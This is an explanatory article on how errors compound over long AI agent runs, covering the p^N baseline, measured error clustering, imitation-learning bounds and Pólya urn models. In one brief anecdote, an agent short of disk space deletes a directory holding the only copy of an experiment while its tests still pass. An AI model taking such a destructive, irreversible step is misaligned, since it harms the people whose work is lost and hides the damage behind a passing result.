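# How errors compound over long AI agent episodes, and what this means for reliability

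## What would happen if an agent's errors were independent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text before choosing again. Agents repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data this way, sometimes over hundreds of steps. People who build them often say that errors "compound" over a long task, which can mean two things. The first is accumulation, where more steps give more chances to go wrong, even if the chance of error at each step stays the same. The second is that one error makes further errors more likely. The simplest mathematical model of a long task includes only accumulation, so it serves as a baseline for detecting any other effect.

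### One run, step by step

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that builds the context, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. The context is the text the model reads before each step, which usually includes its own earlier steps. A step is one action together with the observation that comes back. An episode, or run, is one attempt at a task from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt.

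In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 trajectories on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one of them, an agent running GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the program git. At step 2 the agent issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder. It wrote every page of the site there, from step 7 to step 22, and no error message appeared. At step 23 it tried to save the work to the repository, and git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

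The error in this run is step 2. An error is a wrong step, which a later step may still repair. Here, the agent could have checked its location at step 3 and lost almost nothing. A failure is an episode that ends without the task done or causes harm that nobody can undo. A recovery is an episode in which the agent makes an error but still completes the task.

These distinctions matter in practice because an episode can contain errors and still succeed, or pass its tests and still be a failure because it caused harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that search for and write up information, found at least one error in 97.3% of failed trajectories. Successful trajectories had errors too, in 6.3% of their annotated spans, compared with 17.4% in the failed ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*,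 describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The tests passed, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Studies also define errors differently. Rahman and colleagues count a decision as an error only if it changes something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path to a solution, while Zhao and colleagues count any problematic step. This makes error rates from different studies hard to compare directly.

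### The baseline: p to the power N

Suppose a task needs N steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happens at the other steps. It gets any two steps right with probability p × p, and all N right with probability p^N.

At p = 0.99, an agent has about a 90% chance of getting ten steps right in a row and about a 37% chance of getting a hundred right. The chance of having made no errors drops below one half at step 69.

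Turning the formula round gives the length of task an agent can manage at a required success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p),

rounded up to a whole step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. For s = 0.5 and a p close to 1, it is roughly ln(2) / (1 − p), or 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

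| Accuracy per step, p | Chance that 100 steps are all correct | Step at which the chance of a clean run falls below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,932 |

Raising per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer, even though the gain is less than one percentage point and might be mistaken for noise on a test of single steps. A fixed gain in accuracy also adds more steps as accuracy rises, in proportion to 1 / (1 − p)². An extra tenth of a percentage point adds about 8 steps at p = 0.99 and nearly 350 at p = 0.998. The "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper is that progress seems to be flattening out when measured per step, while the length of the tasks a model completes can still grow at a steady exponential rate.

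Under this formula, requiring a 99% chance of success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of about 69, whatever the value of p. To get a hundred steps right 99 times in 100, an agent can make only about one error per ten thousand steps.

Some models had reached that rate on simple material by 2025. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each standing for a number in a dictionary, and asked for the sum. GPT-5 handled 2,176 words in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. If errors are independent, that implies about one uncorrected error per ten thousand additions. The task is artificial because the plan and all the knowledge are supplied in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent errs when it has to decide what to do next.

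N is also hard to determine, because it stands for the number of steps a task requires, while a trajectory records the steps an agent took. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. Anyone who uses the observed length as N is therefore using errors that have already happened to predict errors.

### LeCun's argument and its two assumptions

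The baseline became famous as an argument against autoregressive language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed each token back in as input for the next. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* In his slides for a talk at MIT that July, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), e is the probability that any one token leads outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. There he calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

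LeCun reused the slide unchanged in his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. He was still making the claim at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

A drawing beside the formula shows a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each token is a branch, and a branch that leaves the smaller tree never rejoins it. People now apply the same argument to agents, with steps in place of tokens.

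It rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues adopt openly for their horizon formula and then drop in their experiments:

- The error rate is constant, and errors are independent of one another.
- Nothing repairs an error, so a single one ruins the result.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, rightly treats the algebra as sound and leaves open whether real systems make errors in the way it assumes. A system with a checker that rejects bad steps can go back and try again, so its success rate need not decay like (1 − e)^n. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

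The assumption that errors are never repaired is false for agents. Zhao and colleagues' agents solved the task in 610 of 1,794 runs (34%), and 71% of those successful runs had recovered from at least one error. If every error had been fatal, only the error-free runs would have succeeded, and the success rate would have been about 10%.

Even where the formula's assumptions hold, long runs aren't hopeless, because a harness can raise p. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. At every step, the system sampled the model several times and let the samples vote. If three samples each err 1% of the time, independently, at least two of them err together only about 0.03% of the time. A majority vote then raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting would help little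 if the samples all tended to make the same mistake. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well because its steps are small and alike, and each has one right answer. Few real tasks divide up so neatly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

### When the error rate depends on history

Independence is the harder assumption to judge, partly because it is easy to misread what p^N requires. Suppose the average step is correct 99% of the time and a task has 100 steps. If errors are independent, 37% of runs are error-free. If one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, 99% of runs are error-free. If every run contains exactly one error, none are. The average accuracy per step is 99% in all three cases, so you can infer almost nothing from it alone about how many runs are error-free.

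The general formula drops both constancy and independence. Define the first-error hazard at step t, written h_t, as the chance that the first error comes at step t, given that all earlier steps were correct. To get through N steps cleanly, an agent has to get past each hazard in turn, so the chance of a clean run is

S_N = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_N).

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any agent. The baseline is the special case in which every h_t equals 1 − p.

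The first-error hazard is calculated only from runs that are still clean, so what an agent does after an error cannot affect S_N. A hypothetical agent might err 1% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. Its chance of a clean hundred-step run is 0.99^100, or 37%, the same as if its errors were independent at the 1% rate. But about 2% of all its steps are wrong, because its errors cluster. Someone who used that average to set p = 0.98 in the baseline would predict about 13% clean runs, far below the correct 37%. This mistake could occur with real agents, since Rahman and colleagues compared steps that follow a wrong step with steps that follow a correct one and found that agents' errors do cluster.

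Dependence between errors matters once repair is possible. Wang and colleagues write the same product for failure instead of first error. The hazard at each step is the chance of failing there, given no failure so far. A run that has not yet failed may contain errors, so its hazard can depend on its whole history, including whether it contains an error, whether the agent has noticed it, and how much later work builds on it. The hazard at step t in the product is an average over all histories without a failure before that step.

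A success rate at one task length doesn't determine how the hazard changes over the task, because when hazards are small, the chance of finishing without an error depends almost entirely on their sum. Suppose an agent faces a 3% hazard at each of its first ten steps, while it gets oriented, and 0.2% at each step afterwards. It completes 100 steps without an error 62% of the time, and so does an agent with a constant hazard of just under 0.5%. At 200 steps, the first agent succeeds 50% of the time and the second 38%. Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones therefore requires an assumption about how the hazard changes. It also requires assuming that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, but Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that they were harder in the long task in paired experiments on two models.

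### An older result from imitation learning

The worry that one error leads to others is older than language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to drive a car or play a game by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. Over a task of T steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step, the learner's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If errors had no consequences beyond their own step, the excess would be at most Tε.

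The extra factor of T arises because one error can lead to many more. An expert driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of a car at the edge. A learner that drifts to the edge is in a situation it never saw in training, where the guarantee of a low error rate no longer applies. In the worst case, it makes an error at every step from then on. The first error can occur at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of errors can reach about T × ε × T, or εT².

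The bound is tight in the sense that mistakes do grow quadratically on some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. At an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. The same count results if each slip makes the outputs wrong from then on, until another slip makes them right again. In that case, 90% of runs contain no mistakes, the same share as with independent errors, and about half of all outputs in the remaining runs are wrong.

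Quadratic growth is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues also show when it can be avoided. If the learner has a low error rate ε in the situations its own behaviour produces, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss once the expert takes over, the excess loss is at most uTε. This growth is linear if the expert can recover within a few steps, because u is then a small constant, but the quadratic bound returns if a wrong action can't be repaired, because u can then be as large as T. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to achieve linear growth. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with these answers added to the training data.

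A language model trained only to continue text that people wrote is much like the learner that has seen only the expert's driving. Training an agent on its own episodes, including its errors, brings it closer to the conditions for linear error growth, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a task in which the first wrong action deletes the only copy of a file.

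## How much more often do agents err after an error?

An agent's errors are dependent if its chance of making one at a given step depends on whether earlier steps were wrong. To measure this, researchers label every step of many runs as correct or wrong, then compare the error rate right after a correct step with the error rate right after a wrong one. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the two rates would be equal.

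An early measurement covers only one type of action, editing a file. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes an agent that used GPT-4 Turbo to repair software, with a harness that checked each edit for faulty code. At least one edit failed in 1,185 of 2,294 runs. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed attempt the chance fell to 57.2%, and it fell further with each additional failure. Another model sorted a smaller sample of 248 unsolved runs by cause, and attributed 23.4% of them to a series of failed edits. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and rejected edits are unusually easy errors to count because the harness reports them at once.

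### Error rates after correct and wrong steps

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues made the comparison for steps of every kind. They collected 2,518 runs: 565 from SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software repositories; 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, which they class as computer use; and 102 from BixBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. Runs averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, 33 on Terminal-Bench and 10 on BixBench, and the longest had 200. Their public benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 of these runs.

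Two people independently marked the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step was the first error. For the remaining steps of the software and terminal runs, the team checked and standardised labels from existing datasets. The science runs have a label only for the first error, so they can't be used to compare consecutive steps.

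| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 565 | 1,851 |
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 259 | 829 |
| Steps | 17,117 | 57,622 |
| Wrong steps | 737 (4.3%) | 6,257 (10.9%) |
| Chance of error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

An error was thus 13.7 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one in software engineering, and 10.9 times as likely in computer use. These rates imply that errors came in streaks averaging about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Independent errors at the same overall rates would give streaks averaging 1.05 and 1.12 steps.

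The streaks are short, and in software engineering most steps after an error are correct. But a correct step can leave the error unrepaired, as when the agent takes a sensible action that builds on a damaged file. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the final step was correct by the annotators' standard.

Some of the clustering may come from how people chose and labelled the runs. One of the datasets behind the step labels comes from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). For each failed run, its annotators started at the failing test, looked for the step that produced the failure, and traced the decisions that led to that step back to the start of the chain. Annotators who work this way look for errors next to other errors and may miss an isolated one elsewhere in the run. Li and colleagues also favoured long runs with "clear failure cascades" for their benchmark. Rahman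 and colleagues rechecked the labels, but that doesn't restore the runs this selection left out.

The labels also miss some errors. In 588 of the 2,518 runs, the agent failed but the annotators found no single decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues call these failures diffuse, the result of several weak decisions. Because every step in such a run counts as correct, the rates of 3.0% and 5.3% are probably too low, and the ratios may be too high.

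### Fresh errors and inherited ones

An error cascade is a series of errors in which an earlier one causes the later ones. Two wrong steps in a row may be unrelated, so Rahman and colleagues needed to know which errors were fresh and which were inherited, meaning caused by an earlier error. After people had decided which steps were wrong, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each run and classified each error by type and as fresh or inherited.

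A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also classified the 6,967 errors. The two models' labels agreed fairly well on whether an error was fresh or inherited (kappa 0.64) and on which of ten broad families it belonged to (0.66), but poorly on the finest categories (0.30). Both models come from Google, so they could share a bias that their agreement would not reveal.

Fresh errors made up 58% of all errors in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Some decline is unavoidable, because the first error in a run can't be inherited and each later error has more earlier errors that a judge could attribute it to. The total number of errors also rises from each third to the next, so agents don't necessarily make fewer fresh errors late in a run.

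The families differ widely in how often their errors are fresh:

| Family of error | Typical case | Share of all errors | Fresh errors within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Invalid command, or repeating one that failed | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | Strategy that can't reach the goal | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | False assumption, wrong diagnosis | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tool and environment | Assuming a missing tool or version is there | 6.9% | 75% |
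| Self-monitoring | Seeing trouble but not changing approach | 4.3% | 19% |
| Memory | Losing information from earlier in the run | 1.2% | 74% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that most faulty actions result from earlier errors in reasoning and planning. An agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed might issue five commands that fail, which makes one fresh error about the environment and five inherited action errors. The percentages fit this account, but action errors are so common that about 1,100 of them are fresh, roughly twice the number of fresh reasoning errors. Slightly more than half of planning errors are also inherited.

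The first errors in runs give better support, because no earlier error can have caused them. Reasoning and planning account for 46% of first errors but 35% of all errors, while action accounts for 24% of first errors and 45% of all errors.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Their annotator was also a language model, Claude. It placed the origin of the typical failure 18% of the way into the run, and most origins were wrong decisions or invented facts. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents later reused the wrong information. A second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure in 34 runs, over a third of the total, though in 8 of these the second fault was in the harness.

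Their work also shows how uncertain the start of a chain is. In 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude chose the same step in 40 and one at most one step away in 52. The two labels have slightly different meanings, since an early false belief can precede the decision that made failure certain. But an annotator who puts the origin earlier will count more later errors as inherited.

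### How long the added risk lasts

The rates from Rahman and colleagues look only one step ahead. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, propose a measure that looks further, and apply it to agents that act in simulated homes and in the game Minecraft. Write e_t = 1 if step t is wrong and e_t = 0 if it is correct, and let t₀ be the step of the first error in a run. The error propagation rate at a lag of k steps is

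EPR_k = P(e_{t₀+k} = 1 | e_{t₀} = 1) − P(e_{t₀+k} = 1 | e_{t₀} = 0).

The first term is the chance of an error k steps after a run's first error. The second is the chance of an error k steps after a matched step in another run. The procedure pairs each first error with a step from a run that has been free of errors up to that point, and the two steps must match in subgoal, task length, type of scene and a summary of the run's state. A value of 0.3 means that an error is 30 percentage points more likely k steps after a first error than in the matched runs.

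Without the matching, the measure would mix the effect of an error with the effect of the circumstances that produced it. A household robot is more likely to pick up the wrong object in a cluttered kitchen than in an empty hallway, and it remains more likely to err ten steps later because it is still in the kitchen. If most of the runs with errors came from kitchens and most of the clean ones from hallways, the higher error rate in kitchens would look like a consequence of the first error. Comparing kitchen runs with other kitchen runs removes this distortion, but not differences that the matching features miss, such as whether the agent misread its instructions at the start.

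In OmniGibson, a household simulator, the excess error rate ten steps after the first error was about 0.3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5, and above 0.453 for Claude 4 Sonnet. It was 0.082 for ReCAPA, the system Zeng and colleagues built to catch deviations early.

An excess of that size after ten steps is hard to explain if an error affects only the next step. If the chance of error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, the rates for computer use in TRAVERSE would give an excess of 53 percentage points one step after an error. Each further step would multiply that excess by 0.53, leaving less than 0.2 points after ten steps. The robots and the terminal agents did different tasks, so the two sets of figures can't be combined. Still, something in the household runs seems to have lasted well beyond a single step. It could be a changed environment, a false belief or a difficulty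 that the matching missed.

The definition of an error may account for some of the increase. Zeng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it breaks a constraint of the task or departs from a reference solution. An agent that takes a different but workable route can therefore have several steps in a row counted as wrong.

Excess risk is also only loosely related to success. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 42.6 on the OmniGibson tasks and ReCAPA scored 50.6, but their excess risk differed more than fivefold.

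Zeng and colleagues also find that, after an error, the risk of another fades more slowly in longer tasks for every model tested. But they define the rate of fading in two ways, and neither subtracts the risk in matched clean runs, so the trend could reflect harder tasks as well as slower recovery.

### Errors in the agent's picture of the task

A single wrong step can leave an agent with a false picture of its task for a long time. Song and Cai (2027) tracked this picture in *World Model Science*, a conference paper due for presentation in May 2027. At each step, they reconstructed the state that the agent's behaviour implied and measured how far it was from the true state. They call a run of steps where this distance stays above a fixed threshold an avalanche, and its size is the sum of the distances over those steps.

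The most detailed analysis of avalanche sizes used τ-bench Retail, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A statistical model with independent errors at the observed average rate produced too little clustering and too few large bursts. A model in which each step's chance of error depends on whether the previous step was wrong reproduced more of the persistence of errors, which agrees with the step-level data from TRAVERSE.

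The abstract goes further and reports "power-law behavior", meaning that very large avalanches are rare but far from negligible. The paper's own model comparison gives this weaker support, because a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off both fitted the avalanche sizes better than a pure power law. The largest avalanches are therefore rarer than a pure power law would predict. In a controlled puzzle, the largest avalanche grew with task length, but almost any model would predict this, even one with independent errors, because longer runs leave room for longer streaks.

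These statistics describe a wrong state, not a series of wrong steps. If an agent enters a false address in a database and then takes twenty faultless steps, the address is still false at the end. The whole stretch can count as one avalanche even though the agent erred only once. Song and Cai found a large gap between the validity of agents' actions and the accuracy of their understanding of the task in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. At the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions, average validity exceeded average accuracy by 0.857, on a scale where 1 is the maximum for each. Validity therefore averaged at least 0.857, and accuracy at most 0.143. Long avalanches are good evidence that damage persists, but they don't show how often agents make new errors because of it.

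### Hard runs supply most of the errors

The rates from TRAVERSE pool steps from 2,416 software and terminal runs, but all 6,994 wrong steps come from 1,088 of those runs. The other 1,328 runs contain only correct steps, so they lower the error rate after a correct step but don't affect the rate after a wrong one.

A rough correction is to leave out the runs without errors and assume that the remaining runs are of average length. In computer use, the error rate after a correct step then rises from 5.3% to about 14%, and the ratio of the error rate after an error to the rate after a correct step falls from 11 to about 4. In software engineering, the ratio falls from nearly 14 to about 6. This adjustment overcorrects if some of the clean runs were lucky, but it also undercorrects because it ignores differences among the runs with errors.

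Those differences are probably large, since the data mix several models and harnesses, and tasks of very unequal difficulty. Li and colleagues divided their tasks into 340 categories and found 66 that all five of their models could solve and 65 that none could. Steps that achieved nothing made up 22% of solved runs and 40% of unsolved ones. Errors could therefore cluster because of hidden run quality, an unobserved feature such as difficulty that sets a run's error rate from the start, even if no error caused another. Pooled counts like these can't show whether errors cluster for this reason or because one error leads to the next.

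Two further results show that such differences can mislead. Song and Cai tried to predict from early signs of trouble which customer-service runs would later go wrong. Their predictor scored 0.616 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well. When Rahman and colleagues pooled their domains, agents that noticed an error seemed less likely to recover than agents that didn't, but within each domain noticing made almost no difference. Most of the noticing happened in computer use, where recovery was rare either way.

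One remedy is to compare runs of the same model on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used data in which 22 models attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. In 515 model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once, so neither its general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference between those runs.

For each task, Lee counted a tool call as a departure from the usual path if half or fewer of the successful runs had used that tool. The next call was also a departure 22.7 percentage points more often after a departure than after a call on the usual path, which more than doubled the baseline rate. A departure isn't necessarily an error, though. An agent using an unusual but workable method may call the same unusual tool several times in a row.

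Comparing runs of the same task also doesn't account for differences between parts of a run. Li and colleagues found that errors in setting up software concentrate early, while edits in the wrong place and mistaken hypotheses dominate later. If an agent spends ten steps trying to install an incompatible library, several of them may go wrong because the installation is hard, not because one error caused the next.

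## How do urn models represent errors that make further errors likelier?

In 1923, the mathematicians Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya imagined an urn to which each draw adds more balls of the colour drawn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) mentions that Pólya used this model to describe the spread of infectious disease, among other things. For an agent, one colour can stand for errors and the other for correct steps. The model can be solved exactly, and the solution shows that runs in which errors cause errors can look just like runs in which they don't, so counts of right and wrong steps can't settle which is happening.

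### The Pólya urn, draw by draw

The urn starts with *a* error balls and *b* success balls. At each step of a run, one ball is drawn at random, and its kind determines whether the step is wrong or correct. The ball is then returned with *c* more of the same kind, so an error raises the chance of an error at every later step, and a correct step lowers it. The numbers of balls don't have to be whole, as *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) points out, because only their proportions affect the draws.

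After n steps with k errors, the urn holds a + kc error balls out of a + b + nc in total. The chance that the next step is wrong is

(a + kc) / (a + b + nc).

You might expect errors to become more frequent as a run goes on. Averaged over all runs, they don't. The chance of an error at step 1 is a/(a + b), and at step 2 it is

[a/(a + b)] × [(a + c)/(a + b + c)] + [b/(a + b)] × [a/(a + b + c)] = a/(a + b).

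After the first step, the error rate is higher in runs that began with an error and lower in runs that began with a correct step, and these changes cancel when averaged across runs. The same calculation works for whatever the urn contains later, so the average error rate stays at a/(a + b) at every step.

The change is in how the errors cluster. After a wrong first step, the chance of an error is (a + c)/(a + b + c), and after a correct one it is a/(a + b + c). The difference, c/(a + b + c), is also the correlation between the two steps, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the two always match. Any two steps of a run have this correlation, however far apart they are, so an error at step 3 predicts an error at step 90 as well as it predicts one at step 4. That is a strange assumption to make about an agent. Markov models avoid it because the recent past counts for more in them.

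As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, and the share of error balls settles at a different value in each run. The process is therefore non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one very long run differs from the average over many runs. Across runs, the final shares follow a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters a/c and b/c. Most runs end up close to the average rate if both parameters are large, but close to 0 or 1 if both are well below 1.

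The first-error hazard behaves differently from the average rate. While a run is still clean, k stays at 0 and the hazard at step t is

h_t = a / (a + b + (t − 1)c),

which falls with every correct step. The average over all runs stays level because runs that have already gone wrong err more often, and this makes up for the improvement in the clean ones.

### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Suppose a = 1, b = 99, and each run has 100 steps. On average, 1% of steps are wrong, so runs average one error, whatever the value of c.

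With c = 1, the chance of a run without errors is 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 and so on up to 198/199. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 99/199, or about 50%. With c = 10, the product is 99/100 × 109/110 × 119/120 and so on up to 1089/1090, or about 78%.

| | Independent steps | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error at step 2 after an error at step 1 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| First-error hazard at step 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
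| Runs without an error | 37% | 50% | 78% |
| Average number of errors in the other runs | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Variance of the number of errors per run | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

Error rates vary widely across the runs with c = 10. If the runs continued indefinitely, half would settle at an error rate below one in 16,000 steps, and about 6% would settle above one in 20. Very few would settle near the 1% average.

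### Which rate stays fixed?

In this example, more runs are error-free when errors cluster more, because the average error rate stays at 1%. If some runs have more errors, the others must have fewer.

People who worry about compounding errors usually picture a different case, an agent that errs 1% of the time until its first error and more often afterward. An urn can represent this if it again starts with 1 error ball and 99 success balls, but gains ten error balls after each error and no balls after a correct step. The chance of a first error now stays at 1% at each step, so 37% of 100-step runs are error-free, as with independent errors. Every step after the first error has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, so 100-step runs average at least 4.3 errors instead of one. In a long enough run, the urn fills with error balls and the error rate approaches 100%.

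In both urns, errors make further errors more likely, but the effect on clean runs depends on the comparison. If two sets of runs have the same overall error rate, the set with more clustering will tend to have more clean runs. If a harness change makes an agent worse at dealing with its own errors, the share of clean runs stays the same and the overall error rate goes up.

In Rahman and colleagues' labelled runs, clean runs were more common than the average error rates would predict if errors were independent. With independent errors at those rates, and every run at the average length of about 30 steps, roughly 26% of the software runs and 3% of the computer-use runs would be clean. The actual shares were 54% and 55%. Some of that gap is an artefact, since runs with diffuse failures count as clean and run lengths vary a great deal.

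### The same sequences from runs of unequal quality

In three steps of the urn with c = 1, the chance of an error followed by two correct steps is 1/100 × 99/101 × 100/102. The chance of two correct steps followed by an error is 99/100 × 100/101 × 1/102. The two chances are equal because the denominators are the same and the numerators differ only in order.

This works for sequences of any length. The chance of a particular sequence with k errors in n steps is

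[a(a + c)…(a + (k − 1)c)] × [b(b + c)…(b + (n − k − 1)c)] / [(a + b)(a + b + c)…(a + b + (n − 1)c)],

where a bracket in the numerator equals 1 if it has no factors. The formula contains the number of errors but not their positions. Sequences with this property are exchangeable.

Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of two outcomes is a mixture of independent sequences. For the Pólya urn, his theorem gives a second way to produce the same runs. This method draws an error rate p from the Beta distribution with parameters a/c and b/c before each run and keeps it fixed. Each step then goes wrong with probability p, independently of the other steps, so no error affects later steps. Runs differ only in their hidden error rate, yet every sequence of right and wrong steps has the same probability as under the urn.

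The match is easier to believe if you imagine watching a run without knowing p. At the start, the best estimate of the chance of an error is the mean of the Beta distribution, a/(a + b). After k errors in n steps, Bayes' rule revises the estimate to

(a/c + k) / (a/c + b/c + n).

Multiplying top and bottom by c gives (a + kc)/(a + b + nc), the urn formula. Errors in the urn make later errors likelier, whereas in the mixture p stays the same throughout the run and errors are only evidence that the run is probably a bad one.

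No number of such sequences is enough to distinguish the two processes. A million runs would give very precise estimates of a/c and b/c but no information about whether any error affected later ones. Conversely, for any mixture of fixed error rates, whether or not it follows a Beta distribution, there is a process that produces statistically identical runs but in which the chance of the next error depends on the errors so far.

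Pemantle regards the exchangeability of Pólya's urn as "a stroke of luck", because most processes with reinforcement lack it. If errors affect later steps differently than in Pólya's urn, the order of right and wrong steps can give some evidence of how. For example, an urn in which only errors add balls produces more errors late in a run than early. But a task that gets harder as it goes would also produce more late errors.

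### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians met this ambiguity a century ago in data on accidents. In 1920, Major Greenwood and Udny Yule published a study of munitions factory records in which some workers had more accidents than chance alone would explain. They considered whether an accident changed a worker's chance of having another, and whether workers were unequally prone to accidents from the beginning. A model of unequal proneness fitted well and led to a formula now called the negative binomial distribution.

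Eggenberger and Pólya's urn starts from contagion but leads to the same distribution when events are rare. William Feller pointed out in 1943 that a good fit therefore can't be evidence for one explanation over the other. True contagion is the usual name for an effect of one event on the next, while apparent contagion is clustering that results from differences between people, factories or, in this case, runs.

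In the early 1980s, the economist James Heckman studied a similar problem in employment data. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later. Unemployment may itself damage their prospects, which Heckman called state dependence, or they may have differed from other people all along in ways that make unemployment more likely. A programme that gives someone a temporary job has lasting benefits in the first case and perhaps none in the second. Similarly, deleting a failed command from an agent's context can prevent later errors if the command contributes to them, but it won't help if the task was too hard for the model.

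The sequence of right and wrong steps doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. An experimenter can hold the task fixed and change only what the model reads. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) does this by comparing how likely the model is to make a tool call before and after the record of that call's failure enters the context.

### TRAVERSE without any contagion

The step-level rates from TRAVERSE are a modern case of the same ambiguity. Suppose that no error had any effect on later steps, and that each run had a fixed error rate from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. In exchangeable sequences every pair of steps behaves like the first pair, so the urn formula for step 2 also gives the error rates after a correct step and after a wrong one anywhere in a run. For the software runs, this means

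α / (α + β + 1) = 0.030 and (α + 1) / (α + β + 1) = 0.404.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 1/(α + β + 1) = 0.374, so α is about 0.08 and β about 1.6. With these parameters, half of all runs would err less than once in 10,000 steps, while about 8% would err on more than a fifth of their steps. Pooling such runs reproduces both rates even if errors don't cause further errors.

Two rates are enough to determine two parameters, so the fit itself is no achievement. Rahman and colleagues' other counts give a test of it, here under the simplification that all runs have the average length:

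| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α and β | 0.08 and 1.6 | 0.10 and 0.79 |
| Steps that are wrong, fitted | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Steps that are wrong, observed | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs without an error, fitted | 77% | 65% |
| Runs without an error, observed | 54% | 55% |

The fitted distribution roughly matches the overall error rates, but it overestimates the share of error-free runs in both domains, by a large margin in software engineering. It puts the errors into too few runs, implying an average of about six errors per software run with any errors, when the actual average was 2.8.

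This rules out the Beta distribution as a good description of the software runs, but other hidden differences in quality between runs could still explain the data. Suppose that about 5% of runs go wrong at 63% of their steps and the rest at 1.9%, again with no influence of one step on another. This mixture matches both step-level rates and the 54% share of clean runs. Anyone with the number of errors in each run could test whether the mixture is realistic, because it implies that a small group of runs contains most of the errors.

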